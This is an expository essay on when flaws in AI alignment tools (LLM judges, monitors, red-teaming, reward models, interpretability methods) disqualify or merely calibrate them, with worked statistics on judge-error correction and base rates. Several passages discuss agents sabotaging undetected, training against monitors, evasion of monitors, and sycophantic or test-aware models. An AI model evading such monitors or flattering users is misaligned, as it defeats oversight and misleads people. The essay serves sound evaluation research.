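# When a Known Flaw Disqualifies an Alignment Tool and When It Only Calibrates It

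## Alignment tools, the claims they support and the possible responses to a flaw

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend, and of checking whether they do. Checking is hard because nobody writes a modern language model's behavior line by line. Training sets billions of numerical weights, and researchers cannot tell from reading them what the model will do in a new situation. Instead, they give the system tasks, attack it, examine its internal activity, score its answers or watch it in use. Here, a tool is any method whose output serves as evidence about an AI system or as a signal for training it. That output, such as a score, a flag or an explanation, is the tool's reading. The claim is what somebody concludes from the reading, for instance that a model is safe to release.

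All of these tools have documented failures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) describes tests that predict real-world behavior poorly, red teams that overlook vulnerabilities, monitors that attackers can evade, and interpretability methods with no clear advantage over simpler ones. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies and governments partly rely on evaluations when they decide whether to release a model. Each time a tool fails in a new way, people therefore have to decide whether to drop it or to measure its error and allow for it.

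### Five kinds of tool

Interpretability methods examine a model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a text. They produce a reading, either an explanation of some behavior or a score for some internal property, which is used to support a claim about the model's mechanism. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which a translation model renders "the doctor" as the Spanish masculine *el doctor*, and a particular neuron switches on each time. This could mean that the model picks the masculine because of the profession, which would be a bias. But if every doctor in the training data was a man and every man a doctor, the neuron may simply respond to men, and the reading doesn't show which explanation is right. Interpretability methods also include sparse autoencoders,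 networks that re-express activations as a few active features meant to be readable by people, which are compared below with methods that need fewer resources.

Evaluations give a system tasks and score the results. Many are benchmarks, which pair a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. The score is usually a percentage, and it is used to support a claim about an ability or a tendency, such as that an agent can manage federal grants or that a model cannot help with a cyberattack. The scoring often covers only part of what is claimed. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) points out that a benchmark for office work may check that an agent's script runs without checking the state of the computer afterward.

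In red-teaming, people or programs play the adversary and try to make a system misbehave. Red-teaming traditionally produces a list of attacks that worked, but increasingly it produces a number, the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers arrive at this number. They take a set of harmful requests, alter them by some method that might get past the system's safeguards, and collect the responses. A human or machine judge then marks each response as a success or a failure for the attacker. The rate is usually used to claim that one system is safer than another, or that a new attack is stronger than an old one.

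A reward model takes a request and a candidate answer and returns a score that estimates how much people would favor that answer. Developers typically fit it to comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The claim, usually unstated, is that a higher score means a better answer.

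A monitor checks a system's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or activations while the system runs, and returns a flag or a suspicion score. For example, a company that runs a chatbot might pass every response through a classifier for unsafe text before the user sees it. The result supports a claim about a single case, such as that this response is harmful, and not about the system as a whole.

### How a dispute runs

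An older episode from language research has all the stages. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Researchers adopted datasets of such sentence pairs to test whether a model grasps meaning. Lee and colleagues recount that these tests failed because models could often give the right answer after seeing only one of the two sentences. The task depends on how the sentences relate, so those models must have been using clues in the wording.

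One side argues that if a model can score high without reading half the question, the scores may never have measured understanding, and other benchmarks may contain similar giveaways. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) takes roughly this position on AI benchmarks in general. It argues that they lack construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure, or at least that nobody has produced evidence of it. It concludes that this leaves many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading, and guilty of overselling claims."

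The other side asks how many test items contain the giveaway and which conclusions depend on those items. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) are closer to this side in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They hold that benchmark scores can support substantial scientific conclusions, provided researchers state their assumptions and gather evidence for them.

The last step is to decide how to respond to the flaw. For the sentence pairs, researchers built harder examples, filtered out items with giveaways, and changed training methods so that models would not learn the shortcuts. The two sides can both be right if they are judging different claims. The giveaway damages the claim "this model understands sentences" far more than the claim "this model will do well on more pairs from the same source."

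### Four possible decisions

Suppose a bathroom scale shows 82 kilos for a person who weighs 80. If it always reads two kilos high, the owner can subtract two. An owner who only wants to measure a change in weight can skip this correction, because the error cancels when one reading is subtracted from another: $(w_2 + 2) - (w_1 + 2) = w_2 - w_1$.

Now suppose the scale shows a random number between 40 and 120, whoever steps on it. Subtracting a correction doesn't help, and neither does averaging, since a hundred weighings will average about 80 for both a child and a wrestler. Averaging does work well when the scale only wobbles a kilo or two around the true weight. A first reading of 82 for an 80-kilo person could come from a constant offset, an error that grows with weight, or pure chance, and the owner can tell these apart only by doing more weighings with known weights.

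People can respond to a flawed tool in four ways. They can correct the number, as with the constant offset, but only if the error is stable and its size has been measured. They can narrow the claim and use the uncorrected reading only for what the error doesn't affect, as the dieter does. They can repair the tool, as the language researchers did with their datasets. Or they can retire it. Whether to do so became a question with SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs discussed below.

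Data on self-driving cars show how a flaw can narrow the claims a tool supports. California required companies to report the miles their test cars drove and their disengagements, the moments when a car left autonomous mode. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) accept these reports as a record of each company's testing but not as a ranking of companies by safety, because companies chose different routes, vehicles and test strategies. Federal crash reports have a related flaw, since they count crashes but not the amount of driving. One analysis partly repaired this for Waymo by calculating its crash rate over 7.14 million miles without a human driver and comparing it with benchmarks for human drivers. That comparison holds only for the kinds of roads and conditions it matched.

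Calibrating a tool means continuing to use it while measuring its error and adjusting either its readings or how much they are trusted. Disqualifying it means no longer accepting its readings as evidence for a stated claim. Narrowing disqualifies the tool for a broad claim but keeps it for a more modest one. Retiring it means disqualifying it for every claim people still care about.

The comparison with a scale makes AI tools seem easier to calibrate than they are, because a scale's owner can borrow a known weight. *The Benchmark Trap* objects that benchmarks measure abstract properties for which no definite metric exists. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the same difficulty in red-teaming, distinguishing the judge $J$ that marks responses from an ideal criterion $s$ that would mark them correctly. They observe that testers generally have no direct access to $s$. If a written policy defines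 misbehavior, experts can stand in for $s$ on a sample of responses, which makes the judge's error measurable. But there is nothing to calibrate the judge against if nobody can say what would count as a correct verdict.

### Validity belongs to the interpretation

Researchers in educational and psychological testing faced this problem long before AI researchers did, and their main answer was to stop asking whether a test itself is valid. Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how people interpret scores and of the actions they base on those interpretations. A score depends on the questions, who answers them and the setting, so the same questions can support a conclusion about one group but not another. He meant the principle to cover any way of observing consistent behavior, not only exams.

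Messick also named two ways for an interpretation to fail. A test may leave out part of the property (construct underrepresentation), or it may pick up things unrelated to the property (construct-irrelevant variance), as when a history exam penalizes slow readers. Messick held that both problems affect all assessments. If that is right, finding a flaw cannot by itself be grounds for dropping a tool, since no tool would be left. What counts as a flaw also depends on the claim. Skill at explaining mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of a broader competence that includes communication. Messick (1990) had written earlier, in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, that validity is "a matter of degree, not all or none".

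In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) turned the idea into a procedure. Anyone who wants to use a score writes out each step of the argument from score to conclusion and the assumption behind it, then checks the assumptions. Ambitious claims need more support than modest ones. Justifying a use takes more than a sound interpretation of the score, so rejecting the use does not necessarily refute the interpretation.

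Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this to machine learning with the formula $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$. The measured scores $M$ of a set of models $F$, together with assumptions $A$, yield an inference $I$. For example, ImageNet is a benchmark in which models sort photographs into categories. To infer how well a model will do on new photographs from the same source, it is enough to assume that the model is independent of the test photographs, that these are independent random draws from that source, and that there are many of them. To infer that the field is getting better at image classification in general, one must also assume that ImageNet represents that wider task.

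In the formula, a discovered failure removes an assumption from $A$. If ImageNet's photographs turn out to be unlike photographs elsewhere, the claim about image classification in general loses its support, but the claim about new photographs from the same source stands because it never relied on that assumption. If the models had instead trained on the test photographs, the narrower claim would be in doubt, and so would the general claim that depends on it. Even then, Freiesleben and Zezulka note that some kinds of dependence between models and test data only widen the margin of error.

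One worry about this approach is that no flaw would ever disqualify a tool, because a claim can always be narrowed until it holds. Suppose one attack method succeeds 65 percent of the time in a study and another succeeds 40 percent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues say of just such a pair of numbers that the judge certainly marked more successes for the first method. But people run these studies to learn which attack is stronger in general, and Kane grants that the more ambitious claims tend to be the useful ones. Narrowing the claim therefore makes the tool less useful, and after enough narrowing the tool may no longer be worth running.

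Under a rival account, validity does belong to the instrument, and a test is valid if the property it is supposed to measure causes differences in the readings. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the two accounts as complementary, which seems right. The random scale is invalid under both, because body weight has no influence on its readings, so they can't support even a modest claim about weight.

### Kinds of error and the uses that tolerate them

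Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 transcripts of an AI agent's work, and the agent committed sabotage in 50 of them. The monitor flags 45 of those 50, along with 95 of the 950 harmless transcripts. The 95 wrong flags are false positives, and the 5 missed cases are false negatives. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a tool flags, here 45 out of 50, or 90 percent. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 855 out of 950, also 90 percent. Whether those figures are good enough depends on what the monitor is for.

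The tool's error rates are quite good if it screens transcripts for human review. Reviewers read 140 transcripts instead of 1,000 and still see nine tenths of the sabotage. They lose some time to false positives, but they can tolerate many as long as the tool misses few real cases.

If the aim is to show that a danger exists, low sensitivity hardly matters. One flagged transcript, confirmed by a reviewer, is enough to establish that the agent sometimes commits sabotage, so even a monitor that caught only 5 of the 50 would have been adequate. An unchecked false positive, however, would invalidate the result. Much red-teaming has this aim. The *Singapore Consensus* cites a competition that found more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use. Those exploits are evidence of real weaknesses regardless of how many others the participants missed.

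The requirements are reversed when a tool is used to show that a danger is absent. Five of the 860 transcripts that the monitor passed contain sabotage, so it would be wrong to call the whole set clean. High sensitivity is necessary for this purpose but not sufficient, because a sensitivity figure applies only to the kinds of case on which it was measured. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) discusses studies in which automated red-teaming found more vulnerabilities than human testers did, at lower cost. Some readers took this as a sign that human testers were becoming dispensable, but the studies compared how thoroughly each searched a list of harms that developers had drawn up beforehand. Neither search would find a harm missing from the list, and Gaikwad found that non-English prompts led a current open model to produce harms that English benchmarks miss. Failures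 of this sort have reached the public. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed that a version of GPT-4o was excessively sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree), and the model went on to affirm unhealthy behavior in some users.

Use as a training target is the most demanding use, because training changes what the tool measures. If the developer trains the agent to avoid the monitor's flags, honest work earns a reward, but so does sabotage that the monitor misses. Training may therefore make that sabotage more common, and the 90 percent sensitivity, which was correct for the original 1,000 transcripts, may not hold for the trained agent. The *Singapore Consensus* warns that monitors may become less reliable once developers optimize a system against their output. Developers can't avoid this problem by limiting reward models to a less demanding use, since their main job is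 to serve as a training target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls reinforcement learning from human feedback an effective way to teach models beneficial behavior, but notes in the same entry that too much optimization for human approval can make them deceptive or sycophantic.

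## Correcting a tool whose error rates are known

Grading thousands of free-form answers by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. The judge reads each question and another model's answer, then marks the answer correct or incorrect. The share marked correct is the other model's score. Judges sometimes mark wrong answers correct and right answers incorrect, but researchers who know how often each mistake happens can use simple algebra to calculate the true score from the reported one. In theory, this makes judge error one of the easiest flaws in an alignment tool to correct for.

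### From the reported score to the true one

Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct answers. The judge's sensitivity $q_1$ is the probability that it passes a correct answer, and its specificity $q_0$ is the probability that it fails an incorrect one. Some passes go to correct answers and some to incorrect ones, so the judge's pass rate is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. It passes 540 of the 600 correct answers and 80 of the 400 incorrect ones, so the reported score is 62 percent. Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives

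$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1} = \frac{0.62+0.80-1}{0.80+0.90-1} = \frac{0.42}{0.70} = 0.60.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language-model judges.

The raw score was only two points off here because the 60 wrong fails nearly canceled the 80 wrong passes. The errors cancel less well for other models. With the same judge, a model that is right 30 percent of the time scores 41 percent, and one that is right 90 percent of the time scores 83 percent. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 42, but their order is still correct. Lee and colleagues show that raw scores are too high below a certain accuracy, which is two thirds for this judge, and too low above it. Someone who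 wants only a ranking might therefore skip the correction, but this is safe only if the judge has the same error rates on both models' answers.

The algebra is exact, but using it on a real judge requires three things. The judge must separate correct from incorrect answers by a clear margin. Somebody must have ground truth, usually human labels, to measure $q_0$ and $q_1$. And the error rates measured on the labeled answers must also hold for the unlabeled ones.

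### A judge that barely discriminates

The denominator in the correction, $q_0+q_1-1$, is Youden's $J$. It equals 1 for a perfect judge, 0.70 for the judge above, and 0 for a judge that passes correct and incorrect answers equally often. Like the random bathroom scale, that last judge gives no information about what it is supposed to measure, and the formula can't be used because it would divide by zero.

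People more often report how frequently a judge agrees with human graders, which can hide a $J$ of zero. Suppose 95 percent of a chatbot's responses are safe. A judge that calls every response safe agrees with the humans 95 percent of the time, but its verdicts give no information about which responses are unsafe. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves more generally that any agreement rate from 50 percent up to, but not including, 100 percent is compatible with verdicts that have no correlation with the truth.

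When $J$ is just above zero, a correction is possible but fragile. If a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.55 each, then $J = 0.10$, and as a model's true accuracy rises from 0 to 100 percent, its reported score rises only from 45 to 55 percent. A model with a true accuracy of 60 percent should score 51 percent. If luck in the choice of questions raises that score to 53 percent, the formula returns 80 percent, so an error of 2 points in $p$ becomes an error of 20 points in the estimate.

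Dividing by $J$ multiplies every error in the numerator by $1/J$. Variance is measured in squared units, so it grows by $1/J^2$, which is about 2 for the better judge and 100 for the worse one. Errors in the measured $q_0$ and $q_1$ contribute too, as the approximate formula that Lee and colleagues use makes plain:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

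Here $n$ is the number of answers with only a judge's verdict, while $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers that humans have labeled. The first term is easy to shrink by running the judge on more answers, but the other two shrink only with more human labels.

A corrected score can therefore be less accurate than the raw one. The worse judge's raw score of 51 percent is 9 points too low. With 200 human labels and unlimited verdicts, the corrected estimate has almost no systematic error, but its standard error is roughly 35 points, so it will usually be further from the truth. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that epidemiologists have known of this tradeoff since at least 2003, when Matthias Greiner showed that the corrected figure can have the larger mean squared error. The raw score is still a poor measure, because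 it would only fall to 47 percent for a model that was right a fifth of the time.

### What the judge adds to the human labels

The 200 human labels could also have provided an estimate of the model's accuracy without any judge, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/200}$, or about 3.5 points. The Rogan-Gladen correction with the better judge, which has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, gives almost exactly the same standard error even with unlimited verdicts, so using the judge adds nothing here.

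Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' responses. None was good enough for the correction to beat using the same labels for direct human evaluation, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels differently. It starts from the human result and lets the judge adjust it. In the refined version, PPI++, the estimate is

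$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{rest}} - \hat p_{\text{labeled}}),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the share of labeled answers that humans marked correct, and the bracket compares the judge's pass rate on the remaining answers with its pass rate on the labeled ones. Say humans mark 57 percent of the sample correct, and the judge passes 58 percent of that sample but 62 percent of the rest. The sample was probably a little harder than the rest, so the estimate should go up. The weight $\lambda$ determines how far. With plenty of verdicts, the best weight is about $\theta(1-\theta)J/[p(1-p)]$, which comes to 0.71 for the better judge and raises the estimate to about 60 percent.

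For the judge with $J = 0.10$, the best weight is 0.10, so the same four-point difference would move the estimate by less than half a point. As $J$ approaches zero, PPI++ gives the judge less and less weight and its estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone, whereas Rogan-Gladen divides by an ever smaller number. The table gives approximate standard errors for a model with a true accuracy of 60 percent, assuming 200 randomly chosen human labels and unlimited judge verdicts.

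| Judge | Raw score | Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $J = 0.70$ | 62% (2 points too high) | 3.47 points | 2.45 points | 3.46 points |
| $J = 0.10$ | 51% (9 points too low) | 35.2 points | 3.45 points | 3.46 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that plain prediction-powered inference, with $\lambda$ fixed at 1, has a smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan-Gladen estimator for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. Tuning $\lambda$, as PPI++ does, reduces the variance further. In the paper's simulations with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

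They also tried both methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rival models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. $J$ ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. Rogan-Gladen gave 90 percent intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide, for a win rate that must lie between 0 and 1. PPI++ narrowed them to between 0.27 and 0.30, but this was no better than using the human votes without a judge. Each calibration set held between 41 and 49 votes, and by the ordinary formula that many votes alone give an interval about 0.25 wide.

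Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many of the judge's verdicts it uses. This matters most for new models, which are often better than any available judge. The limit doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, and savings can be larger when a strong judge marks a weak model. In their experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, right-or-wrong verdicts cut the labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead, the savings also slightly exceeded half for Llama 3 70B, which is about 5 percent less accurate than the judge.

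### Why more verdicts cannot replace ground truth

Human labels are expensive, but *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that one common bias cannot be determined from the judge's verdicts alone, however many there are. Judges that compare two answers often prefer the more elaborate one. Researchers usually try to correct for this by fitting a statistical model to the verdicts and then subtracting the bias. In the model, each answer's appeal to the judge is $\theta_i + c\,x_i$, where $\theta_i$ is its quality, $x_i$ is 1 if it is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, and $c$ is the strength of the bias.

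If we raise the quality $\theta_i$ of every elaborate answer by $\delta$ and lower the judge's bias $c$ toward elaborate answers by $\delta$, every sum $\theta_i + c\,x_i$ stays the same, and so does the predicted outcome of every comparison. The verdicts therefore can't show whether the judge overrates elaborate answers or those answers really are better. In 48 sets of real verdicts, Xu and colleagues found no value of $c$ that fit better than any other, and using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

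A "debiased" score from such a model therefore depends on the assumption that quality and elaboration are unrelated. Where this held, the correction helped five cheap judges with a strong bias toward elaboration identify 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers. But where elaborate answers tended to be better, the correction discounted real quality and made the rankings worse.

Testers can get the missing information in two ways. They can use a small set of trusted labels to check whether the correction brings the judge closer to the truth. In 6,000 simulated decisions, no harmful correction passed this check when it used ten or more labels. They can also write the same content in a terse version and an elaborate one. The two versions are equal in quality by construction, so any preference between them must be bias. Similarly, testers can measure a judge's preference for whichever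 answer comes first by showing each pair in both orders. Some errors can therefore be measured without human labels, but only where testers can build cases whose right verdict they already know.

### Error rates that change from one model to the next

Sensitivity and specificity look like properties of the judge. If they were, a company could measure them once, on one model's answers, and reuse them for every later model. Fiedler examines what happens when it does. If models A and B share the same measured error rates, $q_0$ cancels when one corrected score is subtracted from the other, leaving

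$$\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_B = \frac{\hat p_A - \hat p_B}{\hat J}.$$

When $J$ is positive and below 1, this correction enlarges the raw difference but cannot change its sign. If the judge is harsher on A's answers and this makes the better model look worse, the corrected comparison will still rank the models in the wrong order, with a larger gap between them. Fiedler therefore proposes measuring $J$ separately on each model's answers and reporting the difference, $\Delta J$, alongside $J$.

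He first simulated pairs of models with a true accuracy gap of 5 points. In one series, he varied the judge's quality and kept $\Delta J$ at 0.05. In the other, he kept $J$ at 0.3 for the first model and made the second model's answers progressively easier to judge. Even the small mismatch in the first series made the 95 percent intervals from shared Rogan-Gladen miss the truth too often, and they missed it more often as $J$ fell. In the second series, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores once $\Delta J$ reached 0.3. PPI++ performed much better in both series because it used labels from each model.

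The real test used MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and two fairly small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges saw each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and assessed whether it led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key provided the true labels. Fiedler set aside a third of the questions for calibration and tested on the rest. For the shared correction, he measured the judges' error rates only on Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were an older model whose answers were already labeled and Gemma were a new one.

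On the biology questions, Gemma was right 76.6 percent of the time and Qwen 71.8 percent, a lead of 4.8 points for Gemma. But the judge, Mistral Large, passed 99 percent of Qwen's correct answers and only 75 percent of Gemma's. Its $J$ was 0.382 on Qwen and 0.094 on Gemma, and the interval for Gemma included zero. In the raw scores, Gemma trailed by 12.7 points. The shared correction divided that gap by roughly 0.38, which widened it to 33.0 points with a 95 percent interval from 19.4 to 49.3, so a reader who saw only the corrected result would have been confident, wrongly, that Qwen was more accurate.

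Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the Rogan-Gladen interval then ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was wrong, and its interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, did not contain the true lead. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same pattern. The task may be partly responsible, because the judges assessed reasoning while the answer key covered only the final letter. A judge that rejected poor reasoning would be marked wrong if the final letter was right.

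The other subjects are less dramatic. All the differences below are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Subject | $J$ on Gemma | $J$ on Qwen | True difference | Raw | Shared Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.397 | 0.516 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | 0.094 | 0.382 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Law | 0.142 | 0.184 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
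| Engineering | 0.342 | 0.446 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |

The math row is perhaps the most worrying. Both values of $J$ were moderate and the interval for $\Delta J$ included zero, so the diagnostics did not clearly indicate a problem, but the shared correction produced a significant lead for Qwen even though the two models were practically tied. In law, the raw scores were 72 and 70 percent for models that were right about a third of the time, and the raw difference was almost exactly right only because these two large errors canceled. Fiedler treats $J$ and $\Delta J$ as warning signs, not as tests that a comparison can pass, and advises making a weaker claim when they look bad instead of searching for an estimator that gives a more favorable result.

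PPI++ did best throughout, but it needs fresh labels for every model. Reusing one model's labels for another would not save money, because Fiedler shows that the result would then be unbiased only if $\lambda = 1/J$, which turns PPI++ back into Rogan-Gladen. PPI++ also needs a representative sample, as Lee and colleagues stress. Suppose the judge with $J = 0.70$ is calibrated on old answers that were 75 percent correct, and the new answers are 50 percent correct. Plain prediction-powered inference gives 57.5 percent. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 50 percent, provided the judge's error rates on correct and incorrect answers have not changed. The safer method therefore depends on what has changed since the labels were collected.

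A judge's error rates from validation may not hold in red-teaming, where much can change at once. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with thousands of human labels on responses to adversarial attacks, and found that judges with high agreement in earlier validation often fell to near chance. The human graders saw only responses that another automatic judge had already labeled harmful, which probably made the sample harder to judge than ordinary traffic. Even so, the error rates from the original validation would have been the wrong ones to use in a correction. Error rates can also shift because the model detects that it is being tested, or because it has learned in training what the judge misses.

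### When the thing to detect is rare

Safety claims often concern rare events, for which even a high $J$ may not be enough. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who wants to certify that a model fails less than, say, 5 percent of the time. If the judge catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 10 percent of good responses, it would flag $0.10 + 0.80 \times 0.05 = 14$ percent of responses from a model exactly at the limit. The developer can certify the model if its flag rate is far enough below 14 percent to allow for uncertainty, including uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

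Feng and colleagues derive the exact condition, in terms of $J^2$, under which this large-sample test is more powerful than one based on the human labels alone. If the model's true failure rate is 3 percent, this judge falls far short of that condition despite its $J$ of 0.80, because nearly all responses are good and errors on them outweigh everything else. To meet the condition with the same sensitivity, the judge would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 1.7 percent of good responses.

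The same arithmetic gives worse results for a monitor. Suppose an AI agent takes one million actions, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. Its $J$ is 0.89, higher than that of any judge in the cases above. It flags 90 of the harmful actions and 9,999 (1 percent) of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, so a flag is not proof that the agent misbehaved.

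Correcting the total does not help either. In principle, the Rogan-Gladen correction turns the 10,089 flags back into exactly 100 harmful actions. But if the true specificity is 98.99 percent rather than 99 percent, the monitor raises about 100 more false flags and the corrected count more than doubles, to 212. Measuring specificity to within a hundredth of a percentage point would take about a million labeled harmless actions, which is about as much work as labeling everything the monitor reviews.

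The monitor is still useful as a filter. Reviewers who read only the flagged actions have 10,089 to check instead of a million, and they will see 90 of the 100 harmful ones. About one in 99,000 of the actions they skip is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 of all actions. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a missed action can do and how much reviewing costs.

Developers often summarize a detector by its ROC AUC, the probability that it scores a random bad case higher than a random good one. This number does not change with the base rate, the share of cases that are bad. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defense that stops 90 percent of attacks and leaves 99 percent of legitimate interactions alone. If 1 percent of interactions are attacks, 47.6 percent of its interventions are justified. If 0.1 percent are attacks, only 8.3 percent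 are justified, though the detector and its AUC are unchanged. Since the real base rate is seldom known, the paper recommends reporting results over a plausible range. It also suggests running checks only at high-value decision points, such as large bank transfers, where attacks make up a greater share of cases.

Another option is to run a second automatic check on whatever the first one flags. If a second monitor has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it will pass along 81 of the 90 harmful actions and only about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. Nearly half the remaining flags would then be correct. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that independence often fails when both stages use the same family of model with different prompts, because they tend to make mistakes on the same inputs. The second stage needs a different kind of evidence, a model from another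 provider, or a fixed rule about something the first model cannot fake. In the worst case, the second stage repeats all of the first stage's false flags, and the reviewers still have some 10,000 actions to read.

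## Tools that report findings where there is nothing to find

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead Atlantic salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks, called voxels, and software tests each voxel for a change in signal while a photograph is on display. Their paper, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, reports a significant change in 16 of the 8,064 voxels searched, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

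A voxel counted as significant at $p < 0.001$, a level that noise alone reaches in about one test in a thousand, so 8,064 tests would produce about eight false positives. Neighboring voxels also tend to rise and fall together, which makes false positives cluster, so a total of 16 is not surprising.

Researchers already had a fix, a correction for multiple comparisons, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so an overall error rate of 5 percent would require $p < 0.05/8064$, or about 0.000006, for each voxel. The team used two less drastic corrections, and neither left any significant voxels, even at an error rate of 25 percent. In the later journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of 260 studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had skipped this step, although every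 major software package offered a correction. They asked their field to make correction standard practice and didn't suggest giving up scanners.

We can tell the salmon result is wrong without a theory of the brain, because a dead fish has no brain activity to detect. AI researchers can set up a similar test by running a tool on a network that has learned nothing.

### Randomizing the network

A null baseline is the same tool run on a system known to lack what the tool looks for. For a method that is supposed to reveal what a network has learned, the test has four steps:

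1. Run the method on the trained network and record the output.
2. Make a copy of the network with the same architecture, and replace its trained weights with random numbers.
3. Run the method on the copy, with the same inputs and settings.
4. Compare the two outputs.

If a method's outputs are much the same for trained and random networks, they can't be evidence of anything that training put into the network. A method that reports a learned feature equally often in both has a Youden's $J$ of zero for that claim. If the outputs differ, the method has met a minimum requirement, though it may still be wrong for other reasons.

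Unlike the dead salmon, a random network contains information that a method may be right to detect. Random weights scramble an image or a text without erasing it, so the later layers still carry information about the input. The test therefore shows whether a reading depends on training, but not whether the method reads activations accurately.

### Saliency maps that survived randomization

The best-known early use of this test was on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. The simplest kind, the gradient map, shows the derivative $\partial S/\partial x_i$, which is how much the classifier's score $S$ would change if pixel $x_i$ changed slightly. Guided BackProp, a popular variant, produces a cleaner picture by discarding negative values as it works backward through the network.

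*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) randomized the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the saliency maps at each stage with the originals. Gradient maps changed, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer to mark broad regions. Maps from Guided BackProp and from Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided BackProp with GradCAM, hardly changed even when the whole network was random.

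Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. A network trained this way can memorize its training images, but it does no better than chance on new ones because there is no pattern to learn. On such a network, Guided BackProp's map of a handwritten zero changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as relevant. They point out that an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a classifier, produces strikingly similar pictures. People had often judged saliency maps by eye, and a neat outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of why a network labeled an image "bird."

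Two other methods, Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input, gave mixed results. Their maps assign each pixel a positive or negative number. Randomizing the top layers reduced the rank correlation between the old and new numbers to about zero, but the correlation stayed high if the signs were ignored, and the bird remained visible in the picture. So the signed numbers depend on what the network learned, while a picture of their sizes mostly shows the input. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as full passes.

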